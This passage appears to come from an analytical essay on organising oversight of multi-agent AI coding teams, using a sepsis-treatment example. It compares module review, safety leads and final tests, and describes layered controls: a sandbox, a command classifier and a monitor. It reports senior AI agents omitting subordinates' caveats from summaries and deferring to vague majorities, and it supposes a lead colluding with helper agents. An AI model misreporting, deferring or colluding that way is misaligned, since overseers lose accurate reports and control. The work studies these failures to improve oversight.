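Suppose one coder writes a module that ranks patients by their risk of sepsis, and another writes a module that assigns treatment from the top of the list until the budget runs out. Both modules work, but the budget covers only half of the septic patients, so the assembled program leaves the rest untreated. A reviewer who compares either module with its instructions will find nothing wrong.

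Adding gates on the modules doesn't help when the harm is not in the modules themselves. Every reviewer then approves the module, so $p_B$ is 1, and $p_B^n$ is still 1 for any number of reviewers $n$. This differs from correlated errors, where reviewers all miss the same fault, because here the reviewers may be right about everything they review.

Safety review also failed, which is more surprising because those reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system. One likely reason is that a reviewer has to approve or reject a module when its coder submits it, and the other modules may not exist yet. The reviewer can also only ask that coder for changes, even if the best fix is elsewhere. In the example, the coder who wrote the ranking can't do much about the budget rule.

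Under shared responsibility, every coder could fix problems, but each could leave the job to the seven others. Under central responsibility, the manager alone was answerable, but couldn't edit the code and heard of a problem only if a coder raised it. A safety lead has neither problem, because it is responsible for the assembled program and can edit any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an agent needs both awareness of the system's safety goals and the authority to pursue them. Their results fit this conclusion, although they did not vary awareness and authority separately.

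The experiment omits an obvious alternative, a gate on the finished program. A script could run the assembled classifier on the training patients and block its release if it missed more than 5% of septic cases. That would catch much of this harm with little effort, and without relying on an agent to volunteer to look. The gate couldn't identify what to change, though, and here it would block every program that met the budget, so someone would still have to choose between the two goals. It also works only for harms the designer has thought to measure. The results favour a lead over gates on separate modules, but not necessarily over a good final test.

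### Relying on one lead

When one agent is responsible for safety, its mistakes matter more. Little is lost if the coders become less vigilant, since basic sepsis teams noticed harm in only about a quarter of runs. But a lead who judges the system from the coders' reports may not learn about the harm.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well senior agents use what their subordinates give them. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, played judges, parliamentary committee chairs and conference chairs who decide which papers to accept. As judges, they could check lawyers' claims against a case record, and they repeated a planted false claim in only 2.9% of rulings. As committee chairs, they summarized evidence from witnesses who had each made a main claim and stated two limitations, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, they omitted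 both limitations from 20% to 65% of the claims they cited.

Nobody in that test had a reason to hide anything, but the reader of the report would have known no more than Tirole's principal. The contrast between the two roles suggests that a safety lead should run the assembled program rather than read about it. A coder's note that a module "works on the sample data, though the sample contained few septic patients" might be shortened to "works" in the lead's summary.

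Xie and colleagues gave the conference chairs, who were the senior agents, three vague reviews that opposed the paper's real outcome and one specific review that supported it. The chairs sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions, and in 28% when their instructions spelled out their duties. This was not always deference, because a model that read only the paper sometimes reached the same decision. The chairs sided with the majority more often than the paper-only model did, by 17 percentage points on average. The gap was zero with Claude Opus 5 and 47 points with GLM-5.3. With the fuller instructions, the gap disappeared. A safety lead who has to overrule eight coders therefore needs explicit instructions to judge independently, and the choice of model matters.

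Adding another level of oversight above the lead may not help much. In the conference test, an area chair made a recommendation, and a program chair read the same material and made the final decision. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939. This high agreement is a problem because about half of the recommendations under the basic instructions followed the vague majority.

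Adding a second lead can make a system less safe if each lead relies on the other to run the tests. Suppose one lead catches 80% of harms. Two who work independently and just as hard would catch 96%. But if each expects the other to run the tests and so catches only 50%, together they would catch 75%, less than one lead alone. Two leads do better than one only if each catches more than about 55%. A designer could avoid the problem by giving them different jobs, for example by having one test for missed patients and the other for failures when data are missing.

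It is probably better to back up the lead with checks that don't depend on the team. In the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Martin describes, one lead divided the work, but Anthropic did not depend on that lead for safety. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. Controls like these would not have caught a sepsis program that treated too few patients, because writing one breaks no rule about commands or files. But they would keep working if the lead made a mistake or colluded with the helpers.
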